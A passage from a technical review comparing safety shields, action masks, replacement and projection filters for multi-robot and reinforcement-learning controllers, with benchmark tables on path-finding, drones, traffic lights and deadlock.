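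The rankings also depended on the measure. On maps with random obstacles, the same version of MAPF-GPT solved the most tasks with the shield and HMAGAT the fewest, but HMAGAT had the best median path cost. Vyaltsev and colleagues therefore ran their main comparison without the PIBT shield, to avoid crediting the policy with the shield's contribution.

They also object that the shield is centralised, whereas Veerapaneni and colleagues call it decentralised because only robots in conflict need to communicate. The difference matters more on a crowded floor, where a chain of conflicts can connect a large share of the robots. The shield can also be slow. In Suzuki and Okumura's test with 100,000 robots, it raised the larger MAGAT version's computing time per step from 0.3 to 7.1 seconds, although they used a slower programming language than some earlier studies.

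The corridor study of September 2026 addresses the remaining deadlocks in two ways. Its policy, Decentralized Master-Mind (DMM), lets robots exchange and revise their intended moves several times before acting. In the corridor, this raised the share of compatible choices from about 50 to 95 percent. A second safeguard works alongside the PIBT shield and records the robots' combined positions. If the next move would repeat an earlier arrangement, the safeguard temporarily forbids one of the actions responsible and requests another move.

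With both safeguards, the larger version of DMM solved 1,598 of 1,600 benchmark tasks. HMAGAT solved 1,576 with the same safeguards, and the best search-based planner in the comparison solved 1,569. DMM always used its preferred actions in this test instead of sampling, so randomness is evidently not the only way to avoid repetition.

Vyaltsev and colleagues also found that PIBT alone is not always enough. They tested a smaller version of DMM with the PIBT shield in large mazes with between 131,072 and 1,048,576 robots. It finished all 16 runs. PIBT alone had a success rate of zero, even though it brought most robots to their goals before time ran out (98.9 percent with the fewest robots and 89.2 percent with the most).

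### Shields computed from a formal rule

The shields above prevent collisions in the next step. A formal shield starts from a precisely stated safety rule and computes in advance which actions let the agents keep obeying it. In 2021, ElSayed-Aly and colleagues introduced two kinds of formal shield for several learning agents: a central shield, which checks all the agents' actions together, and factored shields, which divide that work among themselves.

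Adalat and colleagues use "factorised" for a stricter division, in which each agent has its own mask and every combination of permitted actions must be safe. They describe a method by Melcer and colleagues that builds such masks from a central shield. The method starts with one safe joint action and adds actions for each agent as long as all the combinations remain safe.

Suppose the method starts with A going and B waiting at the junction. It can let A wait as well, but it can't let B go, because A might go too. The masks effectively give A the right of way, so the robots don't both have to stop. But B has to wait even when it would be better for B to go first.

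Some rules cannot be enforced by masking each robot's actions separately. In a warehouse test by Adalat and colleagues, an empty robot must not remain directly in front of one carrying a requested shelf. Whether it breaks this rule depends on both robots' moves in the same step. In some situations, none of the empty robot's actions is safe against every possible move by the other, so its mask allows no action.

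In another of their tests, two robots hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third passes through. Separate masks must allow for either one leaving its plate, so they keep the third robot out of the doorways and away from its goal. Contracts solve this by requiring the two to stay on their plates until the third arrives.

*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) measures how much an overly cautious shield can reduce efficiency. The robots can't communicate and see only nearby cells. The cautious shield uses the same rule for all safe arrangements of the robots, so it permits a move only if it would be safe in every arrangement that might apply. Often the only permitted move is to stay put. The permissive shield uses separate rules for different combinations of observations, which leaves more moves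 available.

They tested both on tiny grids with robots that chose at random among the permitted actions, so the results reflect the shields rather than a policy's skill. The table shows how often all the robots reached their goals on a 4-by-4 grid with nine obstacle cells.

| Robots | Viewing distance | No shield | Cautious shield | Permissive shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 cells | 27% | 5% | 93% |
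| 2 | 1 cell | 27% | 6% | 91% |
| 2 | None | 27% | 5% | 30% |
| 3 | 2 cells | 3% | 1% | 53% |
| 3 | 1 cell | 3% | 1% | 26% |

Both shields are masks, and neither allowed two robots into the same cell, although the test did not count swaps as collisions. The cautious shield did worse than no shield, even though 73 percent of the unshielded runs with two robots ended in a collision. Since both shields prevented every collision that the test counted, the difference between them comes from how many safe moves they rejected.

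The permissive shield has a different weakness, which is that it sometimes finds no action that is guaranteed to be safe. With three robots and a viewing distance of one cell, this happened in 41 percent of runs. Increasing the viewing distance to two cells reduced this to 2 percent. Better information can therefore reduce both needless waiting and the need for a fallback.

### What a grid leaves out

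A robot on a grid can stop instantly, and waiting takes one time step whether the robot was moving or standing still. The grid model leaves out momentum, braking distance and energy use, so these results are evidence about traffic flow and deadlock, but not about how much energy is lost by stopping.

A real robot may not be able to stop quickly enough to wait. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s and braking at 1 m/s² needs 1.1 metres to stop, so with one-metre cells it would have to reserve more than the next cell.

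Sidesteps are also harder for physical robots. In their May 2026 study, Vyaltsev and colleagues tested their policy on three small wheeled robots in a maze with 30-centimetre cells. The robots must turn before moving in a new direction, so the researchers split every step into a turn and a forward movement, and no robot could move forward until all had finished turning. A sidestep that takes one step on the grid can therefore delay the whole group.

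For the same reason, a shield that keeps robots moving doesn't necessarily save energy. Suppose the 500 kg robot from the earlier energy estimate moves back and forth between two cells one metre apart, getting no closer to its goal. If it accelerates and brakes at 1 m/s², each move takes two seconds and requires 250 joules of kinetic energy. Its computer and sensors use another 200 joules in that time, whether or not it moves. If braking recovers no energy, the robot uses more than twice as much energy as it would by waiting.

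## Single-controller benchmarks of masking, replacement and projection

Masking, replacement and projection can be compared on tasks with continuous actions, most directly with a single learner. In a benchmark that Krasowski and colleagues first posted in 2022, replacement earned the highest reward on average. Projection changed the policy's action more than four times as often as replacement, even though it makes only the smallest change needed to keep each action safe.

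### Three safeguards with one safety check

The benchmark has two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and keeping a drone at a fixed point. The drone moves only in a vertical plane and is subject to random disturbances, and the controller sets its thrust and tilt. The main results come from the drone task because the methods differed less clearly on the pendulum.

For each task, Krasowski and colleagues computed a set of states in which some action always keeps the system inside the set, despite disturbances. An action passes the safety check if it leads to a state in this set. All three safeguards used the same set, so different levels of caution can't explain most of the results. The exception is the mask over continuous actions, which could allow only a box-shaped subset of the safe actions.

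Each of five common learning algorithms was trained ten times with each safeguard. DQN and one version of PPO choose from a discrete set of actions, while TD3, SAC and the other version of PPO choose from a continuous range. The replacement safeguard drew a safe action at random. The table shows the reward after training, with values closer to zero being better. The percentages are intervention rates.

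| Learning algorithm | Replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (menu) | −0.05 (0%) | −0.09 (12%) | −0.15 |
| PPO (menu) | −0.13 (2%) | −0.34 (46%) | −0.25 |
| PPO (continuous) | −0.39 (23%) | −0.31 (47%) | −0.43 |
| TD3 (continuous) | −0.19 (12%) | −0.25 (26%) | −0.16 |

With SAC, replacement changed 5 percent of actions and had a reward of −0.15, while projection changed 52 percent and had a reward of −0.20. Averaged over all five algorithms, replacement changed 8 percent of actions with a reward of −0.18, and projection changed 37 percent with a reward of −0.24. Masking has no comparable percentage because a mask acts before the policy chooses an action.

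The ranking of the methods depended on the algorithm. Projection did better than replacement with continuous PPO, and masking did best with TD3. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that masking performs well with discrete actions, but on the drone task it earned less reward than replacement with both discrete-action algorithms. With discrete PPO, the differences between methods were about as large as the variation between individual test runs.

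Without a safeguard, the three continuous-action algorithms violated the safety condition 94 to 96 percent of the time. The discrete-action version of PPO had no violations in the final tests even without one, and its reward was −0.11. Random replacement barely reduced its reward, while projection reduced it a lot.

The reward mainly measures how close the drone stays to its target. The size of the control actions changes the reward by at most about 1 percent, so a high reward does not mean the drone used little energy.

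### Why small corrections led to more corrections

Projection moves an unsafe action to the edge of the safe set. Krasowski and colleagues noticed that this often left few safe actions at the next step, so the policy's next action was more likely to be unsafe too. The car 12 metres from the line has the same problem, because the smallest correction uses up its spare stopping distance. Replacing the unsafe action with a random safe one usually leaves more room.

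Small numerical errors could also leave the projection optimisation without a solution, in which case the safeguard needed an earlier plan or a separate controller to fall back on. Because projection intervened often and is complex to implement, Krasowski and colleagues advise against it unless an engineer already has a suitable barrier function or predictive controller. They suggest that future filters move the action slightly inside the safe set instead of to its edge.

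Because the intervention rate ignores the size of each change, projection could intervene more often and still change the actions less in total.

A fixed penalty for each intervention reduced the average rate from 8 to 6 percent for replacement and from 37 to 24 percent for projection. The effect was largest for projection with the menu version of PPO, where the rate fell from 46 to 2 percent and the reward improved from −0.34 to −0.24. With SAC, the rate fell only from 52 to 49 percent.

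### A mask over traffic-light phases

Masking did better in a test where the learner controlled traffic lights. Müller and Sabatelli (2022), in *Safe and Psychologically Pleasant Traffic Signal Control with Reinforcement Learning*, simulated the afternoon rush hour at a junction in Lemgo, Germany. The learner chooses among eight phases, each a fixed combination of red and green lights. Safety rules limit which phase may come next and when. For example, one phase that lets pedestrians cross must last at least 10 seconds, and a switch from east-west to north-south traffic requires a few seconds of red for everyone.

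They compared three controllers:

- The first has a safety layer, which is a form of replacement. If the controller requests a forbidden phase, the layer keeps the present one, or moves on if that phase has reached its time limit.
- The second masks the forbidden phases.
- The third has a mask with extra rules against switching patterns that might stress drivers, such as turning a direction red and then green again before anyone else has had a turn.

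Müller and Sabatelli trained each controller five times and tested each trained version in ten simulation runs. The table shows each controller's average over its best three versions.

| Measure | Safety layer | Mask | Mask with extra rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue length | 55.0 m | 51.3 m | 53.5 m |
| Longest wait for vehicles | 62.2 s | 53.3 s | 58.4 s |
| Average speed | 9.5 m/s | 9.7 m/s | 9.5 m/s |
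| Stops per vehicle | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Travel time | 53.1 s | 50.5 s | 51.4 s |
| Longest wait for pedestrians | 14.1 s | 18.7 s | 14.8 s |

The mask did better than the safety layer on every vehicle measure except stops, where they tied. Some of this gain came from making pedestrians wait longer. The reward gives a second of waiting four times as much weight for vehicles as for pedestrians, so shifting waiting time from vehicles to pedestrians could increase the masked controller's reward.

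The difference is larger when the average includes all five controllers instead of only the three best. Vehicles then stopped an average of 0.89 times with the safety layer and 0.76 times with the mask. Two of the five controllers with the safety layer got stuck during training, and their vehicles stopped about 1.1 times each. Müller and Sabatelli attribute the masked controller's more reliable training to its having fewer actions to explore.

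The extra rules removed part of the mask's advantage, and the controller's total reward fell to about that of the safety layer. In this small example, a stricter mask reduced efficiency for reasons unrelated to safety.

The mask selects signal phases and does not control vehicle braking, so the study gives no evidence about whether masking accelerations would cause full stops. It does show that masking can work well when the action set contains useful alternatives.

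### Masks that keep a continuous range

The box-shaped mask in the 2022 benchmark could discard many safe actions. In 2024, Stolz and colleagues introduced masks that can follow more complicated shapes, as long as the set of allowed actions is convex, meaning it contains every action between any two allowed actions. They tested ray, distributional and generator masks.

The generator mask gives the policy a new set of controls. Each control runs from −1 to 1, and every combination of settings produces an allowed action. For the car 12 metres from the line, one control would be enough. A setting of −1 would mean full braking at 6 m/s², 0 would mean braking at 3.72 m/s², and 1 would mean the gentlest safe braking, 1.44 m/s². The policy can use the full range of settings at every step, but those settings span a narrower range of actions when fewer actions are safe.

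Stolz and colleagues trained PPO on four tasks with each mask, with random replacement and with no restriction, ten times each. In the first task, a point moves to a goal around an obstacle. In the next two, a drone must stay in place, first in a vertical plane and then in three dimensions. In the last, a two-legged robot learns to walk without exceeding a limit on the combined output of its motors, which represents a battery's maximum power. The table shows the average total reward, where higher is better.

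| Method | Obstacle task | Drone in a plane | Drone in 3D | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of actions allowed | 70% | 28% | 25% | 8% |
| No restriction | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1 |
| Random replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | Too slow to test |

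The masks did much better than replacement on the obstacle and walking tasks and about as well on the drones. Stolz and colleagues suggest, from the first three tasks, that masking has the advantage when the allowed set is not too small. The walking robot doesn't fit this pattern, because only 8 percent of its actions were allowed. This may be because its limit is the same at every step, so the policy can learn a stable way of moving within it.

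Replacement was at a particular disadvantage on that task because 92 percent of possible actions exceed the limit. An untrained policy therefore exceeds it often, and the safeguard then moves the legs at random.

The walking test is also the most relevant of the four to energy use. When Stolz and colleagues trained PPO without enforcing the power limit, it earned slightly more reward than with the ray mask but exceeded the limit almost all the time. The mask kept the robot within the limit. They did not compare total energy use, which can be high even when peak power is limited.

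Better masks need more computation. On the walking task, training took 1.6 times as long with the generator mask as without a restriction, and 2.7 times as long with the ray mask. The distributional mask would have taken about 170 times as long. Masking also requires working out the set of allowed actions for each state, which Stolz and colleagues describe as a major challenge in practice. Their methods can't handle a set with separate parts, such as one for passing an obstacle on the left and another for passing it on the right.

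### A mask that limits steering changes

Masks can also limit how quickly a car changes its controls. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator. The car chooses from 11 steering positions and two throttle settings, and a dynamic mask allows only steering positions within two steps of the current one. The car has no brake action, so the mask could not cause hard braking.

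An alternative design enforces the same limit by having the policy choose a steering change of up to two notches in either direction, rather than a steering position. The study compared both designs with the full action set on 11 routes, with five runs on each.

| Design | Training steps to reach the target reward | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Full menu | 1.88 million | 35 of 55 |
| Dynamic mask | 2.75 million | 35 of 55 |
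| Relative steering | 1.02 million | 43 of 55 |

The agent with the dynamic mask learned the most slowly and completed no more runs than the agent with the full menu, but it steered more precisely. On straight routes, its average distance from the lane centre was less than half that of the agent with the full menu.

Because the mask and relative steering allow the same movements, the difference in learning speed probably comes from how the policy represents its choices. The masked policy still has to learn about all 22 combinations, while the relative version has only ten. The completion figures are weaker evidence, because repeated runs on the same route mostly ended the same way, so the 55 runs of each design were effectively 11 tests.

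### Milder responses before a full stop

Two designs from 2026 are meant to make the safeguard's response more gradual. Cao and colleagues compared AutoSafe, their blending method, with standard safety filters and other safe-learning methods on several simulated control tasks. AutoSafe was about as safe as the filters and matched or exceeded the other methods in task performance. They also trained it on a physical cart that balances a pole.

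AutoSafe needs a safe controller that gives a sensible action in every state, and its efficiency depends on what that controller does. A controller that follows the lane and keeps its distance would slow a car less than one that can only brake. Success on the cart-pole task, where the safe controller is well understood, may not carry over to traffic.

The other design starts from Perception Simplex, an earlier system in which a simple detector uses laser distance measurements to find obstacles that the car's learned software has missed. It can intervene only by bringing the car to a full stop. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, note that this caution can substantially reduce performance even when the learned software is working correctly.

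Their new design first gives the driving software a chance to correct itself:

1. If the proposed action fails the check, the safety layer sends back the limits that the action would break.
2. The driving software computes a new action within those limits.
3. If the new action passes the check, the car carries it out. Otherwise, the safety layer uses its own safe action.

A car that would previously have stopped might now only release the throttle or brake gently. With this method, the driving software can take the rest of the trip into account when it makes its second proposal, whereas projection selects the action nearest to the original.

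The safety layer also receives lane positions from the learned software. This could help it distinguish an obstacle in the car's path from one in the next lane and avoid some needless interventions. Safety standards normally forbid such a link because errors in the learned software could spread to the safety layer meant to catch them. Bansal and colleagues argue that lane detection is suitable because lane and obstacle detection do not depend on each other, so a fault in one does not cause a fault in the other.

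The paper proves that the three-step procedure always produces a safe action if the check never passes an unsafe one and the safety layer always has a safe action available. It also reports better performance than the earlier design. The full stop remains the last resort, so the benefit depends on how often the driving software's second proposal is acceptable.

### Why the rankings differ

The number of available actions explains some of the disagreement. Krasowski and colleagues cite a 2022 driving study in which the agent reached the goal less often with masking than with projection, noting that only three actions were available with masking. They also cite a 2021 study of adaptive cruise control in which the agent learned slightly faster with masking than with projection. The policy has little to learn from when a mask leaves only one or two actions, but the generator mask always leaves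 a range of actions.

The quality of the replacement action also matters. In the drone benchmark, Krasowski and colleagues also tested a fail-safe controller in place of random safe actions. With discrete-action PPO, the intervention rate rose from 2 to 41 percent and the reward fell from −0.13 to −0.34. Adding a penalty for interventions cut the rate to 1 percent and raised the reward to −0.19. With continuous PPO and no penalty, however, the fail-safe controller yielded a higher reward than random replacement, and it did better in an energy-management study they cite.

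Replacement can be milder than either option. Krasowski and colleagues describe one safeguard that takes a ranked list of actions from the policy and uses the first safe one. Another samples random actions near the original and executes the closest safe one, which approximates projection without solving an optimisation problem. Results for "replacement" are therefore weak evidence about full braking unless the safeguard used full braking as the replacement action.

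Training details can matter more than the choice of safeguard. After an override, the learner can record either the action it proposed or the one the safeguard carried out. With random replacement and the menu version of PPO, recording the executed action raised the intervention rate from 2 to 82 percent. PPO is designed to learn from actions its own policy chose, and the replacement actions come from the safeguard. TD3 can learn from actions that other controllers chose, and recording the executed action lowered its intervention rate from 12 to 7 percent.

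In the drone and traffic-light comparisons, every policy was trained with the safeguard it later used, so the results do not show which safeguard would cause the fewest stops if it were added after training.

### What a single learner leaves out

When a safeguard intervenes on a drone hovering alone, it delays no other agents, but a car that brakes in traffic can trigger the safeguards of the cars behind it. A single-controller benchmark can count only the first of these interventions.

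The traffic-light study includes many vehicles, but one controller chooses the lights for the whole junction, so its mask can allow every legal phase. Separate masks for each approach road could bring back the worst-case problem of the merge point.

The drone's disturbances follow the same pattern throughout, so a policy that learns to avoid interventions can keep avoiding them. But in a team, an agent that has learned to stay away from the safety limit may reach it again when its neighbours change their behaviour.

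Random replacement did best on average for the drone, but it is a doubtful choice for a team. In the roundabout simulation, replacing unsafe actions with full braking gave nearly the same throughput as projection. Every safeguard there relied on the prediction that cars would brake along their routes. If a car instead picked a safe action at random, its movements would be harder to predict, and the other cars would have to leave more room around it.

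## Teams of mobile robots and drones: small corrections and deadlock

Projection can bring a team of robots to a standstill without any of them braking hard. Each correction removes only the part of a robot's motion that would take it too close to another robot, but the robot stops if that part is all of its motion. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2016), which applied barrier functions to teams of different kinds of robots, reported deadlocks of this kind.

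### Two robots meeting head-on

Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, proved that this happens when two robots drive straight at each other and each has its goal beyond the other. Their model assumes that a robot can change its velocity instantly. If D is the distance between the robots and D_s is the required safety distance, the safety margin is h = D² − D_s². The barrier condition allows h to shrink at a rate of at most γh, and the robots share this allowance equally. Each may therefore approach the other at no more than

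γ(D² − D_s²) / (4D).

This limit falls to zero as the robots approach the safety distance. The table is based on an assumed safety distance of 0.5 metres, a γ of 1 per second and a nominal speed of 0.3 m/s.

| Distance between robots | Highest allowed speed of each | Time since they were 1 m apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 0.19 m/s | 0 s |
| 0.8 m | 0.12 m/s | 0.7 s |
| 0.6 m | 0.05 m/s | 1.9 s |
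| 0.52 m | 0.01 m/s | 3.6 s |

Neither robot ever slows at more than 0.2 m/s², so a count of emergency braking would miss this standstill entirely.

At the safety distance, the filter accepts any velocity that doesn't bring the robots closer together, including sideways ones. Moving sideways at 0.1 m/s would start to take one robot around the other. But the filter chooses the safe velocity closest to the nominal one. Standing still differs from the nominal velocity by 0.30 m/s and moving sideways differs by 0.32 m/s, so the robot stops.

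If the robot's goal lay 10 degrees to one side, the correction would leave a sideways speed of 0.05 m/s, and the robots could slide past each other. Having one controller head for its goal more strongly than the other does not help, because both still push along the same line.

Grover and colleagues show that in a deadlock, each robot's pull towards its goal exactly balances the push from the neighbours at the safety distance. Three robots can get stuck if they start at the corners of an equilateral triangle and each has to cross to the opposite side. The researchers count one arrangement in which two robots can be stuck together, four for three robots and 18 for four robots.

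In trials with small wheeled Khepera robots, three robots deadlocked and someone had to intervene. Two robots deadlocked only if they started perfectly aligned. Sensor noise made that alignment hard to achieve, so the researchers placed the pair in an artificial deadlock to test their remedy. Exact head-on meetings should therefore be rare in open space, but they are more likely in a narrow aisle, where the walls keep robots in line and leave no room to pass.

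### Sidestepping, giving way and looking ahead

A small random push can separate two deadlocked robots, much as random choices help robots on a grid that keep forcing each other to wait. But the push itself can break the safety condition, and the deadlock may recur once the filter that caused it resumes control. Grover and colleagues instead make the robots circle each other at the safety distance until they have swapped places, then send them on to their goals. They prove that two robots using this method reach their goals without getting stuck again. The detour is short. At a safety distance of 0.5 metres, each robot travels 0.79 metres around the half circle instead of 0.5 metres in a straight line.

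Robots that must stay on fixed paths can't do this and have to adjust their speeds instead. Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, consider warehouse robots in straight corridors that cross. Their central controller minimises the change to each robot's nominal acceleration plus a cost that expresses which robot should give way. For two robots with accelerations u₁ and u₂, this extra cost is, apart from a constant,

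(q₁₂ + q₂₁)·u₁u₂ + u_m(q₁₂ − q₂₁)(u₁ − u₂),

where u_m is the acceleration under full braking, a negative number. If q₁₂ is smaller than q₂₁, the cost falls when robot 1 accelerates less than robot 2. For example, suppose both robots would otherwise hold their speed, full braking is 1 m/s² and the two costs have equal weight. Setting q₁₂ to 0 and q₂₁ to 0.4 makes robot 1 brake at 0.25 m/s² and robot 2 accelerate at 0.25 m/s².

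This happens before the safety condition requires any correction, so the robots no longer reach the crossing at the same time. The controller therefore sometimes changes actions that are already safe, which the proof by Oh and colleagues assumes a filter never does. In return, Rostomyan and colleagues can give conditions under which the robots never all stop before one has cleared the crossing. Their safety margin grows with each robot's stopping distance, which the head-on model above leaves out. They tested the controller only in simulation, where it also handled robot failures.

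A filter can also look further ahead and change speeds before a conflict becomes urgent. *A Predictive Cooperative Collision Avoidance for Multi-Robot Systems Using Control Barrier Function* (2025) notes that two earlier filters of this type resolved deadlocks in small teams by speeding robots up or slowing them down on fixed paths. Neither guarantees that every robot in a large team will eventually arrive.

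### Training drones to stay out of crowded conflicts

With three or more robots, corrections can also conflict. A drone may be able to avoid either of two neighbours but not both, because the turn that clears one leads towards the other. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) shows this with three simulated air taxis. Each pair starts in a state from which it could stay apart, but the three together still come too close.

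Their safeguard has three layers:

1. The learned policy receives a penalty in training when more than one other vehicle is within a certain range and approaching. A single neighbour incurs no penalty, because a filter can handle one.
2. In flight, each vehicle selects the neighbour that poses the most urgent threat.
3. A projection filter makes the smallest joint change to the two vehicles' actions that keeps them apart.

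The filter is off for the first half of training. It then turns on with a safety distance that gradually increases from zero. This gives the policy time to learn the task before the filter restricts it.

Choi and colleagues tested the method with three Crazyflies, palm-sized four-rotor drones, which had to pass through two shared waypoints before landing. The team finished in 12.95 seconds with a policy trained with the filter and in 25.29 seconds with one trained without it. In the slower flight, the filter kept one drone away from others that were passing the first waypoint, so that drone missed the waypoint and had to go round again. The filter was on during both flights, so the result shows the benefit of training with it but not how much the filter itself slows the team.

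A factor of two is probably not typical. In simulations of the same layout, average travel time was 16.9 seconds with the full method and 19.1 seconds with the policy trained without the filter, a difference of 11 percent. A version trained with the filter but without the conflict penalty was slightly faster than both, at 16.1 seconds.

The penalty helped more in simulated air-taxi traffic over the San Francisco Bay Area. The table shows average travel times over 25 random runs.

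| Training | 8 vehicles merging | 16 vehicles on crossing routes |
|---|---|---|
| No filter and no penalty | 676 s | 987 s |
| Filter only | 618 s | 781 s |
| Filter and conflict penalty | 451 s | 661 s |

These aircraft cannot fly slower than 30 m/s, so they never stop. They avoid one another largely by turning, and conflicts make their flights longer. The full method shortened flights by about a third compared with training that ignored safety, and it had the fewest near-collisions in both scenarios.

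In *Enhancing Safety and Performance in Multi-agent Systems and Soft Robots*, a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, Choudhary (2025) addresses the loss of team performance that safety filters can cause when each agent has to avoid collisions and finish its task on time. Choudhary gives an agent's policy information about its neighbours' safety models so that it can choose actions that disturb their paths as little as possible. A projection filter that minimises only its own robot's correction ignores this effect on neighbours.

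### Optimising the whole route instead of the next step

Wang, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation via Constrained HJB-Informed Learning*, attribute many deadlocks to filters that correct a fixed goal-seeking controller one step at a time. Their method, HJB-GNN, learns a value function, which estimates the total future cost of reaching the goal, together with a barrier function and a policy. The policy learns to imitate a control of the form

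u = −½R⁻¹gᵀ(∇V − λ∇h).

Here V is the value function, h is the barrier function, R sets how heavily control effort is penalized, and g describes how the controls move the robot. The multiplier λ is zero when heading for the goal is safe. Otherwise it is just large enough for the control to satisfy the barrier condition, so it changes with the positions of the neighbours.

The comparison method, QP-GCBF+, trains a policy to imitate a fixed controller corrected by a short-horizon barrier filter. In three example scenes with four agents and four obstacles, one QP-GCBF+ agent deadlocked in each of two scenes, and one hit an obstacle in the third. With HJB-GNN, all the agents reached their goals.

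In the larger simulations, Wang and colleagues measured the share of agents that reached their goals without a collision. They trained both methods with eight agents and then added more agents to an obstacle-free square 4.5 metres wide. Each agent had a radius of 5 centimetres.

| Agents | HJB-GNN | Short-horizon barrier filter |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 96.3% |
| 256 | 94.9% | 87.4% |
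| 320 | 89.6% | 74.5% |

Much of the gap at 320 agents comes from collisions rather than deadlocks. More than 15 percent of the baseline's agents collided, compared with almost none of HJB-GNN's. Under either method, at most about 10 percent of agents stayed safe but did not arrive. The study doesn't count deadlocks separately, so outside the example scenes it provides little evidence that looking further ahead reduces them.

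The method also has a proof that agents using the exact formula reach their goals if suitable value and barrier functions exist. But V depends only on an agent's position relative to its own goal. When two identical robots meet exactly head-on, both terms in the formula would normally point along the line between them, so neither term provides the sideways motion the robots need to pass each other. Any sideways motion would have to come from the learned functions or from small disturbances.

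In hardware tests, up to eight Crazyflie drones swapped places across a circle in open space, among large obstacles with inward corners, and with a large obstacle moving among them. Two drones also swapped places around a long obstacle. All the drones reached their goals without colliding. Wang and colleagues did not fly the baseline, so these tests show that the method works on real drones but not that it avoids more deadlocks than a filter would.

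### Training with a filter and flying without it

A safety filter that coordinates a whole team slows down as the team grows, because every pair of robots adds a constraint. Three robots form three pairs, and twenty form 190. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) therefore uses a central projection filter only during training and trains the policy to reproduce the filter's corrections.

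Removing the filter without this step is dangerous. In one experiment, three simulated robots trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm, while the filter was on. When the filter was removed, 98.3 percent of runs included a collision. The filter had hidden the consequences of unsafe proposals and prevented the close encounters from which the policy could have learned.

Their method addresses these two problems separately. It uses implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns only from the actions that the robots carried out, not from the unsafe proposals that the filter replaced. It also generates artificial states in which robots are close to a collision, so no robot has to enter them, and uses the filter to compute the right response. The policy then learns to imitate these responses, a process called distillation. The controller that supplies the filter's input includes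 a sideways component to prevent deadlock, so the policy also learns to go around obstacles and other robots.

The table shows what each part contributes. All the policies trained with three robots among four obstacles and were tested without a filter. The tests with 16 robots had two obstacles.

| Training method | Runs with a collision, 3 robots | Robots reaching goals, 3 robots | Runs with a collision, 16 robots |
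|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% | 100% |
| IQL | 8.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
| SAC with distillation | 0% | 95.4% | 13.0% |
| Distillation alone | 0% | 93.2% | 2.0% |
| IQL with distillation | 0% | 93.4% | 7.0% |

Distillation accounts for most of the safety. Used alone with 16 robots, it led to fewer collisions than the full method, but fewer robots reached their goals (92.6 percent versus 99.6 percent). Giving distillation less weight raised the share of robots reaching their goals in the three-robot test to 97.9 percent without causing collisions, but with 16 robots the same setting led to collisions in 36 percent of runs.

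Across six settings with one or three robots, the policies that sensed only nearby objects had no collisions in 1,800 runs. With three robots and four obstacles, 93 to 95 percent of robots reached their goals under these policies, and only 95 percent did with the central filter. Distillation therefore seems to preserve much of the filter's caution as well as its safety.

The comparison method, CBF-RL, also trains with a filter and removes it afterwards, but it relies on extra penalties in the reward. With four obstacles, 44 percent of runs had a collision and only 11 percent of robots reached their goals. Keeping the filter on after training didn't help, because the penalties discouraged robots from approaching anything, and every route through the crossing passed close to something. A soft penalty can apparently hinder a team more than a strict filter does.

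Gadipudi and colleagues then used the policies, which had been trained with three robots, in teams of up to twenty without further training. Teams of up to eight robots had no collisions. With random starts and goals, 3.3 percent of runs with twenty robots had a collision, and over 99 percent of robots reached their goals. The policy took 0.6 milliseconds per robot, compared with 16.9 milliseconds for the central filter with twenty robots.

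They also prove that small imitation errors don't accumulate. If the policy shrinks the safety margin at most ν faster than the filter allows, a robot can cross the margin by at most ν/α, where α is the filter's gain. With their α of 3 per second, an excess of 0.15 m/s causes an overshoot of at most 5 centimetres, less than the 7.5-centimetre buffer around obstacles. This bound holds for robots that can change velocity instantly. For robots with momentum, the error from acting only at fixed time steps can use up most of the buffer, so the researchers rely on tests instead.

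In 17 of 18 flights with three or five Crazyflies, every drone reached its goal without contact. In the other flight, two drones touched in a narrow gap between obstacles. They had followed their instructions accurately, so the error came from the policy. A strict filter might have stopped both drones in the gap instead.

### What the physical trials measured

| Study | Robots in a trial | Compared on hardware | Main measurements |
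|---|---|---|---|
| Grover and colleagues | 2 or 3 wheeled robots | Projection filter with and without the circling manoeuvre | Whether the robots arrived |
| Choi and colleagues | 3 drones | Policies trained with and without the filter | Completion time |
| Wang and colleagues | 2 or 8 drones | Nothing | Arrival and separation |
| Gadipudi and colleagues | 3 or 5 drones | Full and local information | Arrival, contact, separation and time |

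Physical trials can reveal effects that simulations leave out. Sensor noise prevented the two-robot deadlock that theory predicts, and the contact in the narrow gap exposed a failure that hadn't occurred in 1,800 simulated runs. Wang and colleagues also found that their drones' onboard estimates of position and speed arrived too late to be useful.

They solved this by taking the measurements from cameras around the room, and the other two drone studies also used external cameras. The drones therefore had much better information than they would have outdoors. Gadipudi and colleagues also flew their drones slowly, with limits of 0.375 m/s and 0.56 m/s² along each axis, so a drone moving along one axis could stop within 13 centimetres. A heavier or faster robot would have to start its corrections much earlier.

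None of the trials compared projection with an action mask or with replacing the action with full braking, and none measured energy use. Flight time is a rough guide to a hovering drone's energy use, and by that measure the last drone to finish in the slower flight by Choi and colleagues used almost twice as much as the last one in the faster flight. But flight times vary even when the method stays the same. Three flights by Gadipudi and colleagues with the same type of policy and two obstacles took between 10.1 and 18.2 seconds, so measuring how much a safeguard reduces efficiency would require many repeated flights.

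## Comparisons of complete driving systems and their energy figures

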